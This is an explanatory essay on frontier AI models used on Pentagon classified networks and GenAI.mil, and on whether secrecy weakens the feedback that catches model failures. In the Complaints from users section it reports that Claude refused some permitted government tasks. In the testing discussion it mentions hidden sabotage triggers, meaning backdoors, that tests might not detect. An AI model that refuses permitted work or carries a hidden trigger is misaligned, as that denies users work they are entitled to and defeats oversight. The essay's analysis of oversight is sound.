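# Frontier AI models in classified and government-only use: what happens without public feedback

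## How frontier models reached classified networks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). AI companies have supplied them to American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, and by mid-2026 roughly half of the Pentagon's personnel had used one through the department's own AI platform. Some agencies also run the models on classified government networks, which have no connection to the public internet and are open only to people with a security clearance.

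Suppose an analyst on a secret network asks a model to summarise forty intercepted messages, and the summary attributes a threat to the wrong speaker. The analyst may catch the mistake by checking the messages, or may pass the summary on. The company that trained the model may be unable to see the exchange. Journalists and outside researchers cannot repeat the query, because the messages are secret and the model version may be too. If the analyst misses the mistake, it may therefore go undetected.

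Feedback about a model's failures can be classified by who receives it. User feedback is what the people using a model learn about its failures and report within their own organisation. For example, a supply clerk might notice that a chatbot has added up a column wrongly and warn the rest of the office. Developer feedback is information about failures in use that reaches the company able to retrain the model, as when someone at home presses the thumbs-down button under a wrong answer and the company receives the conversation. Public feedback consists of failures that outsiders such as journalists, researchers, courts and regulators see, report or study. A judge might discover that a lawyer's brief cites cases a chatbot invented, and say so in a published ruling. One error can produce any of these kinds of feedback without the others, since a warning like the clerk's may never leave the office.

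### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

Government-only deployment means supplying a model, or a version of it, only to government users, and it does not have to involve classified data. The Pentagon assigns cloud computing systems an Impact Level (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers secret data. The Pentagon's 2026 announcements place IL7 above those. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 only a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive information.

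Most military users access frontier models at IL5 through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform, which is closed to the public but handles unclassified work. Officials certified all its tools for IL5 at its launch on 9 December 2025, according to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The first tool, Google's Gemini for Government, could use Google Search to support its answers, so the platform was not cut off from the internet as a classified network is.

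Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, placed GenAI.mil's models at IL6 and IL7. This conflicts with the Pentagon's own statements, and Edwards probably confused the platform with a separate set of agreements for classified networks. In the same article, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, says the department was "looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels". That was still a plan in the summer of 2026, and two models that joined the platform at the end of August were added at IL5.

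### From one supplier to several

In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, whose data-analysis software is common in the US military, announced that they would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies inside Palantir's software, on systems cleared for secret data. DefenseScoop reported that, of the companies the Pentagon first lined up for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic already had models in the department's classified work.

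In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts with sensitive but unclassified data. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced a set of models for classified settings only, which agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Anthropic had adjusted these models to refuse less often when given classified material, and said it had built them on direct feedback from government customers. So some feedback from classified use did reach the developer, at least as customers' requests. The company did not say whether it also received reports of particular errors.

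That summer the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those limits show how much the department was prepared to spend, but don't measure how much it used the models.

Use grew fastest on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million people on GenAI.mil by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon had reported 1.3 million at the start of May, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total just below 1.7 million at the beginning of July.

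These totals are a weaker guide to how heavily people rely on the models. The May figure counts everyone who had used the platform in its first five months, however seldom, and the Pentagon said they had entered "tens of millions of prompts". Even 90 million prompts would come to about 70 per person, or one every other day. A small group may have used the platform heavily, but the average is too low for the workforce as a whole to have handed its daily work to AI.

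Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes, PBS reported. In late February President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 5 March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to foreign adversaries and that could force other government contractors to drop Claude as well (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In late August a federal district judge in California ruled against the Pentagon (Deutscher, 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s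 AI models*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation it was reviewing (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Within hours of the February blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the classified networks, Scientific American reported. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for operational freedom, then added limits on surveillance after protests inside and outside the company. Michael told CNBC that the lesson he took from the episode was that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

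On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy their AI on IL6 and IL7 systems, and it added Oracle a few hours later. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies. They are a mixed group, so the number of agreements is not a count of frontier models. SpaceX now includes xAI, Reflection is a newer startup backed by NVIDIA, and Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies.

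The agreements did not mean that the models were already running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had contracts and others were still settling the details. The department did not disclose start dates or payments, and it did not respond when DefenseScoop asked for more information. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised concerns about the agreements, including misuse of the tools and what the department tells Congress and the public about how it uses them (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

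The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok went to GenAI.mil, not to the classified networks. OpenAI announced its version on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it launched on 31 August as ChatGPT Mil, after months of security testing. The Department of War announced Grok for Government the same day, under the supplier name Starshield AI. Both had cleared IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT took more than six months to go from announcement to launch, which is slow for the industry but faster than the Pentagon usually authorises software. Stanley said that authorisation can take up to two years, long enough for a model to be out of date before the department can use it.

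The Pentagon was meanwhile taking Claude off its classified systems. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September and that he expected to finish by the end of that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that everything running through Palantir had moved "months ago". The work still overran the President's six-month deadline, which had passed in late August. Removing the model was evidently difficult, partly because Anthropic's technology was already deep inside the military's systems and those of other large contractors.

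Allied governments have made similar arrangements. The British Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in September 2025 for an isolated cloud that includes AI tools. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer, for models running on French-controlled infrastructure.

### Reported uses, and how firm each report is

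Much of what companies and officials have published describes intentions. For intelligence analysis and planning, the most specific public statement is Anthropic's list of uses for Claude Gov, which includes strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Anthropic said its customers "may choose" to use the models in these ways. The Pentagon was vaguer in May, saying the models would "streamline data synthesis" and "augment warfighter decision-making". It is safe to conclude that agencies had the tools and wanted them for this work, but neither statement covers how often analysts rely on the output or how often it is wrong.

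Much of the classified work may be ordinary paperwork. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that the models could speed up the preparation of briefing papers, rigid forms and talking points, though this is a prediction.

Officials at a conference in September gave Vincent first-hand accounts of GenAI.mil, on the unclassified side, on condition of anonymity. One had told subordinates to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another pays for Claude privately and estimated that 20 minutes with it at home accomplishes as much as four hours on government systems. The same official complained of being unable to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on GenAI.mil. That seems inconsistent with the more than 100,000 custom agents that Stanley had counted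 in the summer, unless access varies from office to office. These accounts are only two people's impressions, but they are a small example of user feedback becoming public, which is easier when the work is not secret.

For cyber work, the evidence is more about access to models than how they are used. In May, Breaking Defense wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and belongs to the Defense Department, was "reportedly" using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Mythos was not then available to the public and had a reputation for strong hacking abilities. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer Mythos 5. This lends weight to the May report, since losing access implies having had it, but it falls well short of showing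 which tasks the NSA gave the model.

Targeting support is the most serious of the reported uses, but some parts of the claim have stronger evidence than others. It involves the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for turning large amounts of classified data into information for commanders. Michael has confirmed on the record that Claude ran inside Maven and that military users there have since tried newer versions of ChatGPT, as well as Grok. Claude's role inside Maven is less certain. Capital Brief relayed a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Claude remained a key part of the American campaign in Iran, where Maven was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets by priority. That account attributes the targeting to Maven as a whole. Claude could have been ranking the targets or summarising documents for the people and programs that did, and those two jobs carry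 very different risks.

In mid-2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project for AI-enabled battle management and targeting meant to shorten the time between an intelligence discovery and a commander's decision. Edwards described the project without naming its models.

In September, Michael told reporters that users in Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". This user feedback from a classified system reached the public through an official who was defending the decision to remove Claude. He gave no error rates.

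## The case that secrecy removes the feedback that makes adoption safe

Outsiders could not check Michael's comparison of the models in Maven. How much that matters depends on what outside checking does for a new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They are confident partly because they think organisations see a system fail at small things before they trust it with large ones. If secrecy hides the small failures, there is less reason for that confidence.

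### How failures are supposed to make adoption safe

Narayanan and Kapoor are responding to the fear that a powerful AI might follow an order too literally, with disastrous results. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and which might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Such a robot would never get near important work, they argue, because its behaviour would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

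1. An organisation first gives a new system work in which mistakes do little harm.
2. The system makes mistakes, and somebody notices. *(Assumes that someone sees the failures.)*
3. The organisation withdraws the system, or the developer corrects it. *(Assumes that someone able to act sees the failures.)*
4. Once the system has a good record, the organisation trusts it with more consequential work. *(Assumes that someone sees the failures, since a clean record may otherwise mean that nobody looked.)*
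5. The organisation repeats the process at each higher level of risk, so adoption is slow where mistakes are costly. *(Depends on all of the above.)*

Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". Their main example is self-driving cars. Developers repeatedly improved the cars, drove them in more realistic conditions and collected better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could scale up in each round. Companies with poor safety records also tended to lose out. Cruise had its licence revoked, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

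Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the process has worked badly elsewhere. Social media companies arguably neglected safety for years, and they think one reason is that social harms are extremely hard to trace to a particular recommendation algorithm, while car crashes are much easier to trace. Their account implies that correction will be weak wherever people cannot connect a harm with the system that caused it, and secrecy can keep people from making that connection.

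### What outside checks found in Epic's sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor also use a medical example, in which the developer's own tests missed a serious problem. In 2018 Epic, which supplies electronic health records, released a tool that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch early. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's tests, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

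Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an area under the curve of 0.63. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the tool gave the higher score to the right patient 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites earlier research in which the tool, at its standard alert setting, caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

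Narayanan and Kapoor think Epic's tests missed this problem because one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for sepsis has already spotted it, so the tool was partly predicting what the hospital already knew. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team instead pointed to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified it from billing codes, while the researchers used a definition closer to what matters to patients. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Both explanations are plausible, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues,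 2026) lists both as possible causes. If either is right, Epic could have repeated its own test many times without finding the problem.

Epic released a revised version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, with the old version running silently alongside. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It still raises many false alarms, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

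This looks like the process Narayanan and Kapoor describe, except that the original version was not shut down. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it. Correction was slow and incomplete even though medicine has malpractice suits, published research and professional codes. A fair comparison should therefore measure classified use against what public feedback achieves in practice, which is much less than the paperclip robot example suggests.

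### What Narayanan and Kapoor leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis" because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics" that need deeper study. Shortly afterward, when comparing AI with nuclear technology, they call military AI an area of concern and repeat that the essay does not consider it. Both remarks are in their discussion of arms races, some pages before the argument about trust, but the second clearly applies to the whole essay.

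So evidence that classified use goes badly would not refute them, but it would help to show where their thesis stops applying, which they left open. They also don't define "military AI". Their reason for excluding it fits a targeting system on a secret network much better than a chatbot that fills in leave forms, and it is unclear whether they meant to exclude both.

Their later statements have not settled this. In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. It restates the view that risks arise when people deploy AI, and it does not discuss military use. Two months later, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* set out where they agreed with AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. This joint statement, whose signatories included Kapoor, supported independent auditing and opposed letting AI control critical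 systems autonomously. A military targeting system would presumably count as critical, but that is an inference from a general principle.

### Why Sullivan calls military AI abnormal

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, took up the excluded case in March 2026. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, grants that AI may spread through civilian life much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. He argues that armed forces lack the pressures that make civilian organisations careful. (The views are his own, not the Academy's.)

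Militaries have more reason than hospitals to adopt AI early. Hospitals have good reasons to wait, since doctors may be liable if they harm a patient by relying on a tool that is not yet standard practice, but a commander who waits may lose to an enemy who did not. Neither military knows how much AI will help, so each prepares for the worst case and tries to move first. Procurement rules for urgent or classified purchases make this easier. As evidence from the United States, Sullivan cites the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which puts funding at risk for exercises that make too little use of AI. This pressure threatens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because a military in a hurry may cut short the trial period in low-risk work.

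Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that, in civilian life, companies can neglect safety when other people bear the consequences of accidents. Steamboat and mining companies, among others, once competed at the expense of safety for this reason, and stopped when regulators made them bear the consequences themselves. Sullivan thinks armed forces still leave others to bear most of the consequences of their accidents.

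His financial example is the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four competing AI companies. If the products fail, taxpayers bear the loss. This is fairly weak evidence, since a customer with several suppliers can compare them and drop the worst.

His example from Gaza is much stronger. The Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day with the help of two AI targeting systems, Lavender and Habsora. The law of war requires armies to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike. Even if every target is lawful and every strike passes that test, the total number of civilian deaths the law permits rises with the number of targets. This harm can occur without any individual output being wrong, so even a perfect system for reporting errors would miss it. However, the two systems are not frontier models of the kind in Maven, so the example shows how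 armies behave but provides little evidence of how often Claude or ChatGPT makes mistakes.

Sullivan also points to Ukraine, where the government-backed body Brave1 runs a programme called "Test in Ukraine". Foreign arms manufacturers bring their products to the front and receive performance data from combat. If a product fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences.

Civilian lawsuits expose some AI failures, for example when job applicants sue over a biased hiring tool. Sullivan argues that military systems escape most of this outside checking. Classification keeps the data from independent researchers, secrecy law can keep a failure out of court, and even insiders often have no correct answer to compare a system's output with. Outsiders still dispute how well Lavender and Habsora worked, and Sullivan thinks they have no way to find out.

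In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws its cases from news reports and so has the same biases as the news. A failure on a secret network would normally not enter the database, so anyone who used it to compare civilian and military AI would undercount military failures.

The mechanisms are more worrying together than separately. An army in a hurry could still learn from its mistakes if it suffered the consequences. If it didn't, journalists and courts might press it to change, provided they knew what had happened. Without either the consequences or the outside pressure, correction depends on whether the institution itself wants to find its errors.

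### Is the feedback missing, or only the public part?

That wish may be quite strong, since armies want weapons and intelligence that work. Sullivan describes the usual checks as "structurally weakened, redirected, or inverted", but he does not say that feedback is absent. The checks he lists are market accountability, liability, regulation and external validation, which all come from outside the organisation. The summary of a later podcast, Frazier and Sullivan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, similarly describes meaningful oversight as limited. Sullivan's argument is good evidence that public feedback is scarce. He offers much less evidence that user and developer feedback are scarce, and some of his examples suggest the opposite.

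Ukraine is the clearest of these cases. The head of Brave1 promises manufacturers that "feedback from technical and military experts comes almost instantly". Developers there get feedback from an active war faster than developers in most civilian industries get it from their users. Sullivan uses the case to show who bears the costs, and it does, but it also shows that military use need not cut developers off from feedback.

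The same may not hold for classified networks, because an AI company may be unable to see what an analyst types on a secret system, whereas Brave1 invites the manufacturers in. A plausible but wrong summary is also harder to notice than a drone that misses. Even in Ukraine, performance data will mostly show whether a weapon hit its operator's target, and will include harm to civilians only if someone sets out to count it.

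Sullivan also cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012. He uses this as evidence that people in war see what they expect to see. But it also shows that the military's researchers could find a pattern in its past mistakes, which is a kind of internal feedback. The figure covers six years of incidents, so the pattern may have become clear only after many people had been hurt.

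The Epic case supports Sullivan less than it first appears to. The Michigan researchers were outside Epic, but their institution was an Epic customer and they used their own hospital's records. In principle, an intelligence agency could do the same with cleared staff and secret data, without involving journalists. The staff would need enough time, a definition of error that did not come from the supplier, and permission to report bad news.

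Publishing the study warned hundreds of other hospitals and put pressure on Epic to respond, which an internal study would not have done, although Wong and colleagues do not say that the study caused the revision. A classified report might never reach the next agency using the same model. Secrecy may therefore do more to stop news of a failure from spreading than to prevent its initial discovery.

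Even full reporting of failures doesn't settle how many are too many. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that nobody has properly settled this for military use of general-purpose models. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Elected representatives and regulators took part in deciding what was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations are now setting the limits themselves, citing the race against China as justification. If they are right, an agency could record every error and still use an unreliable model for more important work, because it has no agreed standard for rejecting the model.

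They also reject average human performance as a standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This argument needs qualification. The misidentifications of 2007 to 2012 happened long before frontier models existed, and a fixed limit could keep out a system that would have made fewer of them. Unpredictable errors are a good reason to require AI to outperform people by some margin, but ignoring the comparison would overlook the harm of not using AI.

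### Office work and targeting

Sullivan treats GenAI.mil and battlefield systems as one phenomenon, but his mechanisms fit GenAI.mil much less well. If a chatbot on GenAI.mil fills in a form wrongly, the form comes back and the same office has to redo it, so the mistake mostly affects that office. The work is unclassified, and whoever filled in the form can complain to colleagues. Of his mechanisms, only the pressure to adopt early clearly applies, as in the office where all work had to go through AI.

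Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to keep such cases apart when they warn in their original essay that risk may vary far more between tasks in one field than between fields. Their *AI as Normal Technology* guide adds that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields. For example, a survey found that most American doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. By the same reasoning, GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users do not all use AI to make military decisions.

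Routine office work is harder to distinguish from high-stakes use on classified networks. An analyst may treat summarising forty intercepted messages as office work. But if the summary names the wrong speaker, the error can end up in a briefing and affect a commander's decision, and the person harmed may be thousands of miles away. The risk depends on where the output goes, which the analyst may not know when asking for it.

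At least among these large programmes, the sensitive work also came first, which fits poorly with the idea that trust grows from less critical work to more critical work. Anthropic and its partners announced Claude for secret systems more than a year before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. The Pentagon could reply that the early trials had already taken place among the public, who had been using Claude since 2023. That defence works only if failures in public use resemble the failures that matter on a secret network.

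## The case that government provides its own feedback

If journalists and courts cannot see a failure on a secret network, the military has to find it. Defenders of rapid adoption think it is well placed to do so. Soldiers may die if a tool gives them bad information, so they have more reason than most customers to notice errors and complain about them. The military also tests models before using them, and can switch suppliers if a model disappoints. On this view, feedback from users can largely replace the public feedback that models get elsewhere.

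Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael thinks the department's main mistake has been using too little AI for a long time. He believes it must now rapidly bring AI into the work of its whole staff.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

The main official statement of this view is an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior leaders on 9 January. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". He considers moving too slowly riskier than "imperfect alignment".

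Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment". He probably meant roughly what AI researchers mean, which is that a model is aligned if it does what its developer and users intend. But the surrounding sentences are about adoption rates and how long projects take, and elsewhere in the strategy he uses "aligned" only in its everyday sense, so he may have meant that the department's many offices need not all agree before a project goes ahead.

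Hegseth compares two risks without estimating either. Delay is risky, since an analyst working without AI may miss a warning buried in hundreds of reports. But the balance of risks must differ between office paperwork and battle management, and he applies the same rule to both.

His case for speed rests partly on learning from use. He wants units to get new tools early, give feedback "within days not years", and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Developers improved self-driving cars in a similar way, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to start where mistakes do little harm, whereas Hegseth started seven projects together, including GenAI.mil and Agent Network. Agent Network extends from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). The projects begin with experiments and demonstrations, which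 provide some trial period, but the strategy doesn't require a model to be shown to work in office tasks before a unit tries it in targeting.

Hegseth also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. ChatGPT's move to GenAI.mil took more than six months, so the department was still far from that pace in August. Meeting the target would give users better models but less time to learn each model's weaknesses. A unit might discover that a model confuses speakers in long transcripts, then receive a replacement that doesn't have this fault but has a different one.

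The strategy is ambiguous about testing. Hegseth orders the removal of "blockers to" data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. Read literally, the order is to remove whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he sees some testing rules as obstacles. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute, so the order's effect on testing depends on what the board decides.

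Hegseth also ordered measures of "usage and mission impact", and under the strategy this feedback will be the main basis for future funding. Mission impact is sensible to measure, though he doesn't say how. Usage is a poor guide to whether a model works. The official who told subordinates to run every piece of work through AI raised usage whether or not the output was any good.

### How the department tests a model before approving it

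The most detailed public account of the testing is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August ruling against the Pentagon by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic supplies a new version of Claude to the department or to one of its main contractors. The department and outside cloud providers then run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results from models and with people's answers. The department can approve the model for operational use only after this testing. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluations, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

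In the earlier example of intercepted messages, testers could choose forty whose speakers they already know. They could then check whether the model attributes each threat correctly, and whether an analyst given the same messages does better.

Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down, or see what users type. To correct a fault in the model itself, the company has to train a new one, which goes through the tests again. Because the running model does not change, test results still apply to it months later, but any fault the testers missed also remains until the model is replaced.

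This account rests on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in making the tests sound thorough, because it was trying to show that the Pentagon could detect tampering. But the Pentagon did not rebut the declaration, and its lawyers relied on the same description in their own argument, so it is fairly safe to believe the tests take place. Their quality is much less certain, since the court's description omits the number of prompts, the passing score, and whether any model has failed.

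The arrangement avoids one of the problems in the Epic case, where the developer tested its own tool. The customer chooses the tasks and judges the answers, and it can use secret material that the developer has never seen.

The government's lawyers expressed less confidence in testing when doubts about it helped their case. At a hearing in July, they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Two of the three appeals judges in the parallel case had similar worries. One called the model "unpredictable" and the other called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

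These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The lawyers were worried about hidden sabotage, where a supplier trains a model to behave well until some rare trigger appears. Testers can measure how often a model summarises reports correctly without knowing whether such a trigger exists. But accidental faults can also be rare and hard to trigger. If the department cannot rule out sabotage, it also cannot be confident that it has found every accidental fault.

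### Complaints from users

Government users do notice some failures and get them fixed. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the agency and outside partners to adapt the model to the agency's work. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also found that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. Complaints about refusals evidently reached both the company and senior officials.

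However, a refusal is about the easiest failure to notice, because the user does not get what they asked for. A wrong name in a fluent summary may prompt no complaint. The CDC's work was also unclassified.

Anthropic told the district court that, outside the contract negotiations, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Those customers may have been happy with Claude, but all such models make mistakes, and a company that hears only praise is probably not hearing about individual errors. Analysts may have reported these errors only to colleagues, or not at all.

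The comparisons officials described in September 2026 were also mostly about speed, preference and convenience. Besides his remarks about ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission". One official who uses GenAI.mil warned against overselling the department's progress and complained that the platform couldn't be connected to email or other software. These comments are useful to software buyers, but they don't show which model makes fewer mistakes about who said what, or whether anyone in Maven has counted those mistakes.

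### Switching suppliers

Michael argued that the Pentagon should have several suppliers because the best model changes every month, or perhaps every week. He said relying on one model had been a mistake, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals and left troops with worse tools.

Having several models also helps analysts find errors. An analyst could give the same forty messages to two models and look into any disagreement. This would miss mistakes that both models make, which may be common if their developers trained them on much of the same text. It would still be an easy check, and it wouldn't require giving outsiders access.

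Suppliers will try harder to avoid errors if they expect to lose work over them. The department has shown that it can drop a supplier, but Claude's removal is weak evidence that it does so because of errors. The department and Anthropic had fallen out over contract terms, not Claude's performance. Three days before the blacklisting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in a meeting with Anthropic's leaders, according to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute. He also told them that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns.

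Part of Anthropic's objection was a warning about performance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Michael that, based on the company's training and testing, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company had other reasons, including the threat that mass surveillance poses to democratic values. The Pentagon answered that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations, which is a reasonable position on who should decide. But a rival watching the dispute could conclude that it is safer not to tell the customer what its model does badly, and competition would then suppress feedback.

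Removing Claude from the classified systems also took more than six months, even though the president had ordered it. Hegseth's strategy requires programme managers to buy AI systems with standard connections, so that they can replace one component without the main contractor's help. If that works, the department could drop an unreliable model much sooner.

### What tests before approval can miss

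Suppose a model makes a particular serious mistake once in 10,000 uses. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test prompts without making that mistake (0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times), so testers would usually approve the model without seeing the mistake. Even if they saw no failures of any kind, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000. Across the tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil, this mistake would happen thousands of times.

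That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of real ones. Epic's original tool was much more accurate in some health systems than in others, and military work probably varies more than health care does. Testers who write prompts in peacetime cannot know which slang, code words or false messages a model will face in the next war, and an enemy has good reason to produce material that confuses the model.

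More prompts help with the first problem but do little for the second. The department can reply that testing continues in the field, which is the point of Hegseth's rapid feedback. In that case, it depends on users to catch whatever the tests before approval miss.

### Cuts at the weapons testing office

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) office independently judges whether new weapons work before they reach troops. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop redundant functions and any not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

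The cuts reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to a GAO finding cited in an August letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (2026). The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 to 173, but the load still rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six, leaving aside military staff. GAO reported that the officers who assess individual programmes had more of them to cover, some in areas of warfare they did not know well. The office also lost senior civilians whose rank had helped it deal with the military's programme leaders as equals.

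Fast-tracked programmes get the least attention. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's accelerated routes for buying weapons, even though it had received $10.6 million two years earlier to expand its oversight of them. GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The troops might eventually discover these shortfalls themselves, with worse consequences.

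By August the office had also removed all its public reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress had demanded an explanation. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money.

These cuts are only indirect evidence about frontier models. The district court said the department and its cloud providers tested Claude, but did not name this office, and those testers may have all the staff they need. The cuts matter more for weapons and command systems that contain a model, because someone has to test the whole system as troops will use it. A model that summarises accurately when tested alone can still cause harm if the software around it hides the uncertainty in its output from a commander.

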